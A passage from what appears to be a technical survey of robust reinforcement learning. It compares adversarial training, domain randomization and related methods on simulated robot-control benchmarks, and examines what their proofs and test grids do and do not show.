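3. Improve the agent by one small step, then return to step 2.

They proved that every policy produced during training is robustly stabilizing if the agent's step size is below a stated limit, and that the policies converge to the equilibrium. After $N$ rounds, the error is at most proportional to $1/N$. In step 3, RARL instead makes many agent updates against a frozen adversary.

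Solving the adversary's problem completely in every round takes a lot of computation. In simulations, training from a robustly stabilizing start also worked when the players took turns making one update each, and when they updated simultaneously. But with some intermediate numbers of adversary updates, training failed even from a good start. None of these schemes has been proven to converge.

An engineer can repair an unsuitable starting policy before training. Zhang and colleagues measured the worst amplification at slightly higher and lower values of $k$ and moved $k$ in the direction that reduced it. When they started from $k = 4.6$, this method brought the policy into the robustly stabilizing range, and training with one update per player then converged.

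The convergence proof assumes exact gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, extended convergence results for linear robust control to methods that learn from sampled runs. Neither proof covers the hopper, because its dynamics are nonlinear and its adversary is not penalized for the force it applies.

### The swap test

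Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether trained agents were near an equilibrium. The adversaries added their actions to the agent's, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. An agent at the equilibrium would do at least as well against any other adversary of this kind as against the optimal one. To check this, they repeated the training with different random seeds and ran each agent against the adversaries from the other runs, with 20 trials per pairing.

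Agents trained against a single adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against those from every other seed. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that single-adversary training had found a poor local optimum. Agents trained against three adversaries generally did well against all of them. This might be because the three were weaker, since each trained on only a third of the episodes, but the agents trained against them also did better in simulators with altered physics.

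The return at the end of adversarial training is therefore a poor measure of robustness. It can be high because the agent is robust or because the adversary is weak, and low because the adversary is strong or the agent is poor. For this reason, Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings by performance in separate altered simulators. The swap test takes almost no extra compute when an experimenter has already trained several seeds.

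A harder test trains a new adversary against the finished, frozen agent. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 15 simulated control tasks, with strong adversarial forces, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. On average, RARL agents scored 5.7 percent lower than agents trained with no adversary, even though they had been trained to withstand one.

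### Training against more than one adversary

One response to overfitting is to look for an equilibrium between *mixed strategies*, in which each player draws its policy from a probability distribution. This removes the problem of non-convexity because the average return is linear in each player's distribution. But distributions over network weights are too large to store, so Kamalaruban and colleagues only approximate them, using noisy updates known as Langevin sampling. In tests by Reddi and colleagues, agents trained this way scored 16.6 percent below agents trained without an adversary.

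Vinitsky and colleagues use a simpler approximation, populations of adversaries in which each adversary trains only on the episodes it plays. The objective does not reward the adversaries for differing. They diverge because their starting weights and training data are random.

Training against a population of adversaries helps because real adversaries improve slowly, and an agent that overfits to one adversary's pushes remains vulnerable to another's. If every adversary were a perfect best response to the agent, each would do the same maximum damage, and a population would add nothing. The hopper's scores in altered simulators rose with up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the scores declined because the total experience was fixed, so adding adversaries left less training for each.

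### Strengthening the adversary gradually

The linear example shows why an agent should be reasonably robust before it meets a full-strength adversary. A *curriculum* therefore starts the agent against an easy opponent. Reddi and colleagues vary the adversary's rationality rather than its force. Their adversary chooses a push $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{-R(b)/\tau}$, where $R(b)$ is the agent's return after that push and $\tau$ is a temperature.

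Suppose one push leaves the agent with a return of 40 and another with 60. The adversary chooses the more damaging push 55 percent of the time at temperature $\tau=100$, 88 percent at $\tau=10$, and almost always at $\tau=1$. Training begins at a high temperature, where the pushes are nearly random, and lowers it as long as the agent's return stays above a threshold the engineer sets.

Against newly trained adversaries, these agents scored 4.2 percent above agents trained without an adversary. Agents trained with the same schedule applied to the adversary's maximum force scored 14.7 percent below that baseline. Weak but well-aimed pushes may therefore be a worse starting point than strong random ones, although the experiment doesn't show why.

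### Updates that anticipate the adversary

In an ordinary gradient step, the agent treats the adversary as fixed. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that the agent should move as the leader, because users choose a policy first and the environment then tests it. If $\theta$ are the agent's weights, $\psi$ the adversary's, $\psi^*(\theta)$ the adversary's best response and $f$ the agent's return, the leader follows the total derivative

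$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}.$$

The second term accounts for how the adversary will react to the change.

In an example from Tanabe and colleagues, $x$ maximizes $y^2-x^2+4xy$ and $y$ minimizes it. When the players take turns making best responses, $x$ and $y$ grow in magnitude without limit. If the player choosing $x$ leads and accounts for the adversary's best response, $y=-2x$, it maximizes $-5x^2$. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 then halves $x$ at every update, so it converges to the equilibrium at zero.

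The drawback is that the update needs second derivatives. For a network with 10,000 weights, the matrix of second derivatives has 100 million entries. Huang and colleagues used the method on small tasks, where it reduced the variation between training runs.

### Keeping the task solvable

An adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's return has an incentive to make the task impossible. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled another car's aggressiveness. The adversary soon learned to block the lane before the agent could enter it, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp.

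They therefore rewarded the adversary for the agent's *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the agent's return there. They credit the idea to PAIRED, a 2020 method by Michael Dennis and coauthors. If the lane is blocked, no driver can earn anything, so the regret is zero. The adversary gains more from traffic that a better driver could handle. Against this adversary, the agent learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane.

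Regret is the transfer loss measured in the adversary's environment instead of the real system. If neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy, the agent's policy would have the smallest worst-case transfer loss over the environments the adversary can create. Adding a sheet of ice, where every policy earns 0, to the three floors from the friction example makes the worst-case return 0 for both policies A and B, so it can't be used to rank them. Their largest regrets are still 50 and 40, so B remains the better choice.

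The best possible return is unknown, so a second agent trains in the same environments to estimate it. If this agent performs poorly, the adversary overlooks environments that are hard but solvable.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) allows an adversary's attack in a given state only if a policy adapted to that attack could still recover a chosen fraction of the gap between the worst-case and undisturbed returns. If these returns are 0 and 100 and the fraction is 0.6, a return of 60 must remain achievable. This rule permits strong disturbances on open ground but only weak ones on a narrow bridge that the robot has to cross. In a small grid world with altered dynamics, the standard robust solution avoided the path to the goal, while the solution under limited attacks reached the goal.

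With neural networks, the method has to estimate these returns from a slightly older copy of the agent's policy. Schott and colleagues have tested that version only on a simulated half-cheetah with disturbed observations, using three training runs per setting. A fraction of 0.6 worked best. They leave disturbances to the dynamics for future work.

Lee and Lee limit the adversary by having it maximize the ratio of the agent's cost to the squared disturbance, which doesn't require deciding which tasks are solvable. Doubling the force quadruples its square, so the adversary gains from a larger push only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. The ratio doesn't change the direction of the agent's gradient. When Lee and Lee applied a constant sideways force of 4 to the upper link of a simulated double pendulum, their controller fell in 8 percent of episodes, while the alternatives, including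 RARL and controllers trained without an adversary, fell in 54 to 100 percent. On a single pendulum, which is easier to stabilize, RARL had a lower cost than their controller both without a force and under the strongest one.

### Steadier value estimates

Adversarial training also distorts the critic's estimates. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. If the true value is 60 and the critics estimate 50 and 70, the algorithm uses 50. Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that disturbances push the two estimates further apart, making the lower one too low. They penalize the gap between the estimates and reduce the adversary's reward when the robot is already close to falling. Their agents had the highest average return against newly trained adversaries on four tasks, but the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between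 training runs.

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger group of critics. The algorithm adds a bonus for disagreement to their average estimate, which encourages exploration early in training and fades later. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole and gets a reward only when the pole is near the top, the agents averaged 335 against newly trained adversaries, compared with 107 for RARL. Langevin sampling and a hand-designed curriculum scored 0. The spread of RARL's results was larger than their average, so some runs probably succeeded and others failed completely.

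### What the proofs cover

| Method | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Double loop on linear systems | Convergence to the equilibrium from a robustly stabilizing start |
| Leader-follower updates | Convergence to a local solution, under regularity conditions |
| Bounded rationality | The optimal policies at a fixed temperature are an equilibrium of the softened game |
| Reward-preserving limits | Which policies are optimal under the limited attacks |
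| Group of critics | Accuracy of the value estimate, if every critic is right on average |
| Adversary populations | Nothing yet |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | Nothing yet |

The game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium under mild conditions, but a finite run of noisy updates may not get near it. The leader-follower guarantee is local, so a policy that satisfies it could still fail the swap test.

*UACER* claims more than its proof supports. It states that its method inherits convergence to an equilibrium from RARL and from the curriculum of Reddi and colleagues, but Reddi and colleagues write that alternating training does not ensure convergence, and the linear example is a counterexample. The proof about the critics also treats the average of a finite number of critics as exact. With five independent critics, the standard deviation of the average's error is still 45 percent of a single critic's.

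### What a trained policy is certified against

A policy can have a guarantee even if training didn't converge. In the linear example, anyone can calculate the worst amplification for a given $k$. At $k=5.50$ it is 0.75 of the allowed limit, which certifies the controller against every disturbance, including nonlinear ones, regardless of how the engineer found the controller.

Computing the exact worst-case return is impractical for a neural network that controls a simulated walker. If the policy earns 250 against the adversary it trained with and 180 against the strongest of ten newly trained ones, its worst-case return is at most 180, up to sampling error, and could be far lower. Ten more adversaries trained with the same algorithm may miss the same weaknesses.

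This also weakens the argument that a force adversary covers errors in mass, because that argument depends on the true minimum over all adversaries. If the trained adversary is weaker than the one that imitates a 2 kg object, the return measured against it may be higher than the return at 2 kg. The engineer would have to run the policy at 2 kg to find out. Without a separate argument that covers the remaining adversaries, a trained policy is certified only against those it has been tested against.

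## Simulation benchmarks on the range of dynamics used in training

A newly trained adversary can miss a policy's weaknesses, but when only a few physical parameters are uncertain, a tester can instead run the policy at many values of each. Most robustness benchmarks do this over the parameter ranges used in training. They test whether domain randomization gives the best average performance and adversarial training the best worst-case performance.

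### The common design

The usual testbed is MuJoCo, a physics engine. Its standard tasks include the hopper, the half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant", a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor, and a pole balanced on a cart. Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from these six, and later studies reused their design:

1. Choose one to three parameters and a range for each. The hardest hopper task varies friction from 0.1 to 3, torso mass from 0.1 to 3 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.
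2. Train ten policies with each method, each from a different random seed, for 2 to 5 million steps.
3. Place ten equally spaced values on each range, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 test simulators.
4. Run each finished policy 30 times in every simulator and average the returns.
5. Record the lowest of these averages as the worst-case score and their mean as the average score, then average both scores over the ten policies.

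The worst-case score is therefore the return in the worst simulator on the grid, averaged over chance events and over training runs.

### What the newest benchmarks measure

Recent benchmarks are much broader. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or dynamics. In one experiment, a large language model acted as the adversary by reading the state and reward and returning a falsified state. This lowered the return of a simulated ant more than uniform random noise did. Standard agents lost return quickly as random noise increased, especially if they had trained without it. But Gu and colleagues tested neither domain randomization nor RARL, and they usually scored policies in the original environment, so their results don't show which method performs better in the worst case.

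*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implements both methods and 21 other algorithms in one library. Its main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 altered settings, with five training seeds and 20 test episodes per setting. It scales returns so that 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task. Algorithms designed for robustness scored higher than standard ones at all four levels of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

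Domain randomization did best under changed dynamics among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator. It was built on soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses the entropy bonus. A method that trains against falsified observations did best under disturbed observations and, less predictably, under disturbed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of disturbance a method targets does not reliably predict where it works best.

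In *RobustRLlib*, domain randomization has the better average scores, but an average can hide a complete failure in one setting. The comparison is also uneven, because RARL ran on older learning algorithms than SAC, and Chen and colleagues note that the gains partly reflect the strength of the underlying learner. High scores can also hide excessive strain on a robot's joints. On a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, domain randomization and SPiDR both reached 99.6 percent performance, but SPiDR kept joint strain within the allowed limit in 84 percent of episodes, while domain randomization exceeded the limit in every episode.

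### The worst-case comparison

Evidence on the worst case comes mainly from narrower studies. *RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six MuJoCo tasks and reports scores for five of them, each with three varying parameters. It compares five algorithms over ten seeds, all using TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy using two critics. Plain TD3 trains on a single simulator. Each cell of the table gives the worst-case score, then the average score, as plain returns.

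| Robot | Plain TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | NR-MDP | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 960 / 4,651 | −745 / 4,198 | 2,323 / 5,577 |
| Half-cheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | −212 / 207 | −819 / 1,389 | 2,032 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 170 / 276 | 6 / 340 | 274 / 1,193 |
| Humanoid | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 48,318 / 92,972 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
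| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 360 / 2,493 | 16 / 1,501 | 2,214 / 4,311 |

Domain randomization had the highest average score on every robot, as intended. M2TD3, whose adversary sets the simulator's parameters, had the highest worst-case score on every robot except the half-cheetah.

Domain randomization had better worst-case scores than RARL on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, and RARL had better scores on the ant and humanoid. (The paper's discussion swaps these two groups.) The scores varied widely between training runs. Counting only differences of more than two standard errors, domain randomization beat RARL on the half-cheetah and walker, RARL beat domain randomization on the ant, and there was no clear difference on the hopper or humanoid. By the same standard, M2TD3 beat domain randomization only on the ant.

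NR-MDP, whose adversary blends its own action into the agent's, had a lower worst-case score on the grid than plain TD3 for all five robots. It did well against its own adversary, earning about 10,990 on the half-cheetah and 3,140 on the hopper, so the low grid scores don't show that training failed. The grid varies masses and friction, and altered joint torques cannot reproduce many of those changes. RARL has a similar mismatch because the suite's ranges for it are forces on chosen body parts. For these two methods, the grid tests whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another.

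Tanabe and colleagues reduced this mismatch by modifying RARL so that the adversary sets the simulator's parameters and the learning algorithm is DDPG, which TD3 was designed to improve on. Domain randomization, running on TD3, had a better worst-case score than this version on 18 of the 19 tasks. It also did better on 18 of the 19 when they tested RARL with its original learning algorithm.

The choice of learner accounts for only part of this result. When Tanabe and colleagues rebuilt their method on DDPG, its worst-case score was higher than domain randomization's on 7 tasks, compared with 13 on TD3. But the DDPG version still beat the DDPG version of RARL on all 19 tasks and M3DDPG on 17. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the advantage over M3DDPG to M3DDPG's more pessimistic critic.

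M2TD3 beat domain randomization on 13 of 19 tasks, but by the two-standard-error rule it clearly won only 7. Domain randomization clearly won 1, and the other 11 were undecided.

The fairest test of RARL's own aim is in the same study, where Tanabe and colleagues ran it on TD3 using the force-disturbance tasks that Pinto and colleagues had released. For each finished policy, they trained three new adversaries for 2 million steps each, measured the agent's return every 100,000 steps, and kept the lowest of the 60 results. RARL scored below domain randomization on four of five robots and below plain TD3 on three. On the hopper, the worst-case returns were about 500 for plain TD3, 820 for RARL, 1,790 for domain randomization and 2,640 for M2TD3 adapted to forces. Each method had only five policies, and results for the domain-randomized hoppers varied widely. Still, the result agrees with Reddi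 and colleagues' finding that RARL agents can be less robust than agents trained without an adversary.

### Replacing the game with a series of ordinary problems

Zouitine and colleagues' incremental worst-case search (IWOCS) avoids training two players simultaneously. It relies on the known result that, if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the policy uses only the current state, the best worst-case return equals the optimal return in the hardest single member of the set. IWOCS can therefore look for a robust policy by searching for hard simulators, each of which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

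1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the parameter range for the values at which the current policy earns least.
3. Train an ordinary policy, a specialist, in the simulator with those values.
4. Build a combined policy. In each state, it compares the specialists' estimates of their own future return and acts like the specialist with the lowest estimate.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the search finds nothing worse than the estimates predicted or when the training budget runs out.

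A specialist's estimates are unreliable in states it never visited. Each specialist therefore has a network that predicts the next state under its own dynamics. The combined policy ignores any specialist whose latest prediction was far off, and uses the default policy if no specialist is left.

The MuJoCo ranges aren't rectangular, and nobody has proved that IWOCS reaches the robust solution, but it performed well on the 11 tasks with two or three parameters. It had the highest worst-case score on 7 tasks with a grid search in step 2, and on 6 with a search algorithm that scales to more parameters. On the two-parameter hopper, the grid version scored 3,358, M2TD3 scored 533 and domain randomization scored 468. On the two-parameter ant, the grid version scored 2,270 and M2TD3 scored 4,130. IWOCS had a better average than domain randomization on 9 of the 11 tasks.

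Several differences make this comparison hard to interpret:

- IWOCS learns with SAC, while the scores for its rivals come from the earlier TD3 and DDPG experiments. Plain SAC, trained on a single simulator, already had a worst-case score of about 1,400 on the two-parameter hopper, more than twice M2TD3's. On the walker, plain SAC reached only 800 and IWOCS about 4,000, so the learner does not explain everything.
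- The prediction check gives IWOCS information about the physics. A specialist trained on a slippery floor will mispredict the next state on a grippy one, so the combined policy can react to the friction. The rival policies see only the current state.
- The budget of 4 or 5 million steps covers training but not the searches. One search can test 600 parameter settings for each of 10 prediction thresholds. If each test is one episode of up to 1,000 steps, that is up to 6 million more steps.

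Zouitine and colleagues also report that IWOCS improves on plain TD3 by 2.04 times as much as M2TD3 does, averaged over tasks. That figure is unreliable because they appear to have misread some of the baseline scores by a factor of ten. For the two-parameter humanoid, they use 7,300 as plain TD3's worst-case score, but the published score is 73,000. M2TD3 scored 65,000 there, so it did not improve on plain TD3.

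### Why an average-case method can win on the worst case

No policy can have a higher worst-case return than the exact solution of the worst-case problem. So if domain randomization has a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 over the range M2TD3 trained on, M2TD3 has not found the exact solution. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimizing the worst case is less stable than optimizing an average. An error in finding the worst parameters misdirects the policy's updates.

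The possible gain from solving the worst-case problem exactly can also be small. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ be the policy with the highest average return over the range. Any policy's worst return is at most its own average, and its average is at most that of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$, so

$$\max_\pi\min_\xi R(\pi,P_\xi)\ \le\ J_\nu(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}).$$

The gap between the average and worst-case scores of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is therefore the most that any worst-case method could add to its worst-case score. The table uses measured rather than exact scores, for three tasks from Tanabe and colleagues in which one parameter varies.

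| Task | Domain randomization, average | Domain randomization, worst | Largest possible gain | M2TD3, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 2 | 3,440 | 3,420 | 20 | 2,880 |
| Half-cheetah, friction 0.1 to 3 | 8,110 | 6,760 | 1,350 | 5,270 |
| Pole on a cart, pole mass 1 to 31 | 932 | 318 | 614 | 822 |

On the hopper task there was almost no room for improvement, and M2TD3 lost more than 500 points because its training was less stable. On the pole task, domain randomization did well over most of the range but badly for light poles, and M2TD3 achieved most of the possible improvement.

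The bound assumes that domain randomization has found the policy with the best average, which it doesn't always do. On the two-parameter hopper, M2TD3 averaged 2,510 and domain randomization 1,890. M2TD3 had the higher average on 6 of the 19 tasks, though usually by a small margin.

Results depend heavily on the width of the range. When Tanabe and colleagues raised the upper limit of the hopper's friction from 2 to 3, domain randomization's worst-case score fell from 3,420 to 528 and M2TD3's from 2,880 to 621. Its average fell only to 2,570. So domain randomization tends to do better on narrow ranges, where a good policy does well everywhere, and M2TD3 is more useful on wide ranges that include a few very hard simulators. Results also depend on the robot's body. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that domain randomization does well on the half-cheetah because the robot stays balanced even when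 its mass or friction changes, so its policy has little need to be cautious.

Some methods combine the two objectives. Tanabe and colleagues tested a variant of M2TD3 that trains on all five of its candidate worst parameters, weighted by how often each has recently been the worst. Its worst-case score was higher than M2TD3's on 9 tasks and lower on 10. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, sample simulators at random, favoring those that are harder for the current policy, and combine this with a learned adversary. They argue that neither domain randomization nor existing adversarial training fully solves the problem of altered dynamics. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better returns than both domain randomization and M2TD3 in most of its environments as physical parameters vary. As with IWOCS,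 the method's inventors ran this comparison, which may favor it because they know best how to tune it.

### What the grid can miss

The benchmarks vary only one to three parameters, whereas Peng and colleagues randomized 95 for a real robot arm. Adding many more is impractical because each one makes the test grid ten times larger. Testing one policy on three parameters takes 30,000 episodes, and five would take 3 million. Combined changes can harm a policy much more than single ones. In the *RobustRLlib* tests, the strongest online method lost more than half of its undisturbed score when several kinds of disturbance occurred together, a larger loss than any one of them caused.

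A grid can also miss the true worst case. Ten equally spaced values that include both ends of a range leave gaps of a ninth of the range, so a policy that fails only in a band a tenth of the range wide could pass every test. The worst values can lie outside the grid too. The parameter values that Zouitine and colleagues list from their searches are consistent with grids that stop one step short of the upper end of each range. On the two-parameter half-cheetah, the worst friction found in all ten runs was 3.61, the largest value on such a grid, but the range extends to 4, and friction between 3.61 and 4 may be worse.

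Random variation distorts the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy is equally good in all 1,000 simulators and its returns have a standard deviation of 100 between episodes. With 30 episodes per simulator, the lowest of the 1,000 averages will be about 59 points below the true value by chance. With 5 episodes, as in *RRLS*, it will be about 145 points below. The worst-case score therefore penalizes policies with variable returns, and scores from studies that use different numbers of episodes aren't directly comparable.

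The same method can also score very differently in different studies. Zouitine and colleagues ran the original M2TD3 code on the same three ant parameters as Tanabe and colleagues, with the same ranges and 5 million training steps, but report a worst-case score of 2,323 instead of 100. Their average score for domain randomization on that task is also about twice as high, at 7,501 compared with 3,620. This gap between the studies is larger than most of the differences between methods in either one. Differences in the simulation software or the test grid could be responsible.

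Tuning was also uneven. Tanabe and colleagues gave every method the same settings, which may suit some methods better than others. In *RRLS*, M2TD3 used its inventors' settings and updated its networks on batches of 100 stored transitions, while plain TD3 used batches of 256. Domain randomization had a further advantage in both studies because its training distribution was uniform over exactly the range that the grid tested, whereas an engineer preparing a policy for a real robot has to guess that range.

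## Simulation tests on dynamics absent from training

An engineer's guess about the real dynamics can be wrong in two ways. A parameter may lie outside the training range, such as a friction coefficient of 1.3 when training covered 0.5 to 1.1. Or the difference may be of a kind that training never included, such as a heavier torso for a policy trained only against pushes. Simulation can test both, because the tester can set any parameter to any value.

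The proofs are of little use in either case because they cover only the training simulators or the errors that the adversary's forces can imitate. Experiments are needed to determine how far a policy's robustness extends beyond those limits.

### Training on disturbances and testing on mass

RARL's original evaluation tested robustness to a kind of change absent from training. Pinto and colleagues trained every policy at the simulator's standard mass and friction, with or without a force adversary, using 50 random seeds per task. With the adversary then removed and the simulator unaltered, the best half-cheetah policy trained with RARL earned 5,444, against 5,093 for the best trained without an adversary, and the best walker earned 5,854 against 5,418. The best hopper policies (3,590 with RARL against 3,614 without) and swimmer policies (354 against 358) scored about the same. Averaged over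 all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four robots.

Pinto and colleagues also varied the torso mass, the friction, and both together. They left the swimmer out of these tests because changes in mass hardly affect it. The policies trained without an adversary lost much of their return when friction changed. For most combinations of mass and friction, the RARL hoppers and half-cheetahs earned considerably more.

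These results showed that training with adversarial forces can help a policy handle an unseen mass, but the comparison was weak because it pitted RARL only against training on a single simulator, not against domain randomization. RARL's policies also performed better on average in the unmodified simulator, so part of their advantage at other masses may come from more reliable training. Later studies with other learning algorithms often found RARL less robust than training without an adversary.

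Tessler and colleagues ran a similar test with adversaries that alter the agent's actions. They trained hoppers at the standard mass, removed the adversary, and measured the return over a range of other masses. They searched over five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three ways of adding exploration noise. The PR-MDP, whose adversary sometimes takes over the action, did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP, whose adversary blends its action into the agent's, often did well, but small changes in the settings could radically alter its results.

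Tessler and colleagues then used $\alpha=0.1$ on other simulated robots without retuning. In most cases both methods beat plain training, at both the standard mass and the others. On the inverted pendulum, however, the PR-MDP did worse than plain training. They suggest that the hopper's settings may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for a balancing task. The hopper results are probably somewhat optimistic, because they used the test masses to judge which of the 60 combinations of settings was best.

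Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that the adversary helps by imitating a change in mass. They let the agent act alone during data collection and included the adversary only in the learning updates. The NR-MDP kept most of its improvement, but the PR-MDP needed the adversary in both stages. Based on this result and the higher returns at the standard mass, they proposed that action robustness acts as regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training conditions too closely. In *RRLS*, however, the NR-MDP scored below plain training on every robot's worst case.

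### Interpolation and extrapolation

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished *interpolation* (doing well in simulators similar to those used in training) from *extrapolation* (doing well in different ones). They built three versions of each of six control tasks. The table gives the hopper's parameters.

| Parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
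|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the extreme version, every parameter is outside its random range. The interpolation score is the success rate of policies trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates of three groups of policies: those trained on fixed and tested on random, those trained on fixed and tested on extreme, and those trained on random and tested on extreme. A hopper succeeds if it travels 20 meters.

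They compared two general-purpose learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two specialized methods built on them. EPOpt trains on the worst tenth of episodes, and RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same simulator, so it can adapt in the second. The other policies have no memory. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
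|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the general-purpose algorithms generalize better than the specialized methods. In the interpolation test, the general-purpose algorithms were doing domain randomization, so the finding favors averaging across environments rather than using more elaborate objectives. But most of the specialized methods' poor scores come from training that failed even on the fixed version of the environment. EPOpt helped where it trained successfully. With PPO, it nearly doubled the hopper's interpolation score and improved the scores on the pendulum and half-cheetah, the other two tasks with continuous actions.

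The averages combine tasks with very different results. A2C balanced a pole on a cart in 100 percent of interpolation tests and 94 percent of extrapolation tests. PPO's success rate on the hopper task fell from 86 percent on the fixed version to 40 percent on interpolation and 10 percent on extrapolation.

The extrapolation score does not measure how well randomization prepares policies for dynamics outside their training range, because two of its three parts come from policies trained on a single simulator. Only the third part, from policies trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one, measures this, and the summary score mixes it with the other two.

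### Why wider ranges do not always help

The obvious remedy for a bad guess is to randomize more widely. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 simulated control tasks in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained policies at the standard parameter values and with four widths of randomization, then tested them on 15 simulators near the standard values and 15 *shifted* ones. The ranges are given as multiples of the standard values.

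| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.8 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |
| Joint damping | 0.7–1.5 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.5–2 | 0.3–3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.5–2 |
| Motor strength | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |
| Friction | 0.7–1.3 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–2 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.3–1.5 |
| Link length | 0.95–1.05 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

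Broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training on the shifted simulators, even though the broad and extensive ranges contain all of those simulators and the narrow ranges contain none. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well on simulators entirely outside its range. On simulators near the standard values, narrow randomization often improved on no randomization, and widening the range further could undo the gain.

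Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Wider ranges cover more of the possible dynamics, but they make the learning problem harder and give the policy less experience in any one region. The table shows how quickly this experience shrinks. With uniform draws from the broad ranges, all five parameters fall in their shifted ranges in about 3 percent of episodes. With the extensive ranges, this happens in about 1 episode in 500, and all five fall in their narrow ranges in about 1 in 600. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. The loss of useful experience is smaller than these fractions suggest, because a policy also learns from similar simulators outside the region.

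Excessive caution is a separate problem that would remain even with unlimited training. In the friction example, policy A averages 95 on low and medium friction, while policy B scores 60 on every floor. If the engineer widens the range until high friction makes up half of the distribution, B has the best average, and the robot gives up an average of 35 points on the other floors to handle one it may never encounter. A policy that can identify the friction from its own experience avoids most of this loss.

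Some randomization is often clearly better than none. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum. Varying the mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10 percent during training lowered the average training reward from 428 to 398. On 1,000 test episodes with the same variation, the randomized policy earned 643 and the policy trained on fixed values earned 440. The randomized policy had trained on this range, so the test doesn't show how it would perform with 20 percent variation.

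Hamed and colleagues also compared three types of learning algorithm. PPO learns only from recent runs of the current policy, SAC reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. All three could benefit from randomization, and none had a consistent advantage. PPO often reached good performance sooner by running 2,048 simulators in parallel, so its popularity in robotics may be due more to speed than to robustness.

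The transfer tests used only the best training run for each combination. This hides how often training fails, so if wider ranges make failures more common, the results make those ranges look better than they are.

### Testing each method on the other's disturbance

Lee and Lee trained controllers with RARL and their own cost-to-disturbance method against sideways forces at the standard masses, and with domain randomization on varying masses with no added force. They tested all the controllers at other masses without a force, and under constant forces at the standard masses. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) on the single pendulum over 20 training runs. The force of 6 was far above the force adversaries' limit of 2.5.

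| Training | Standard simulator | Force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization (mass) | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
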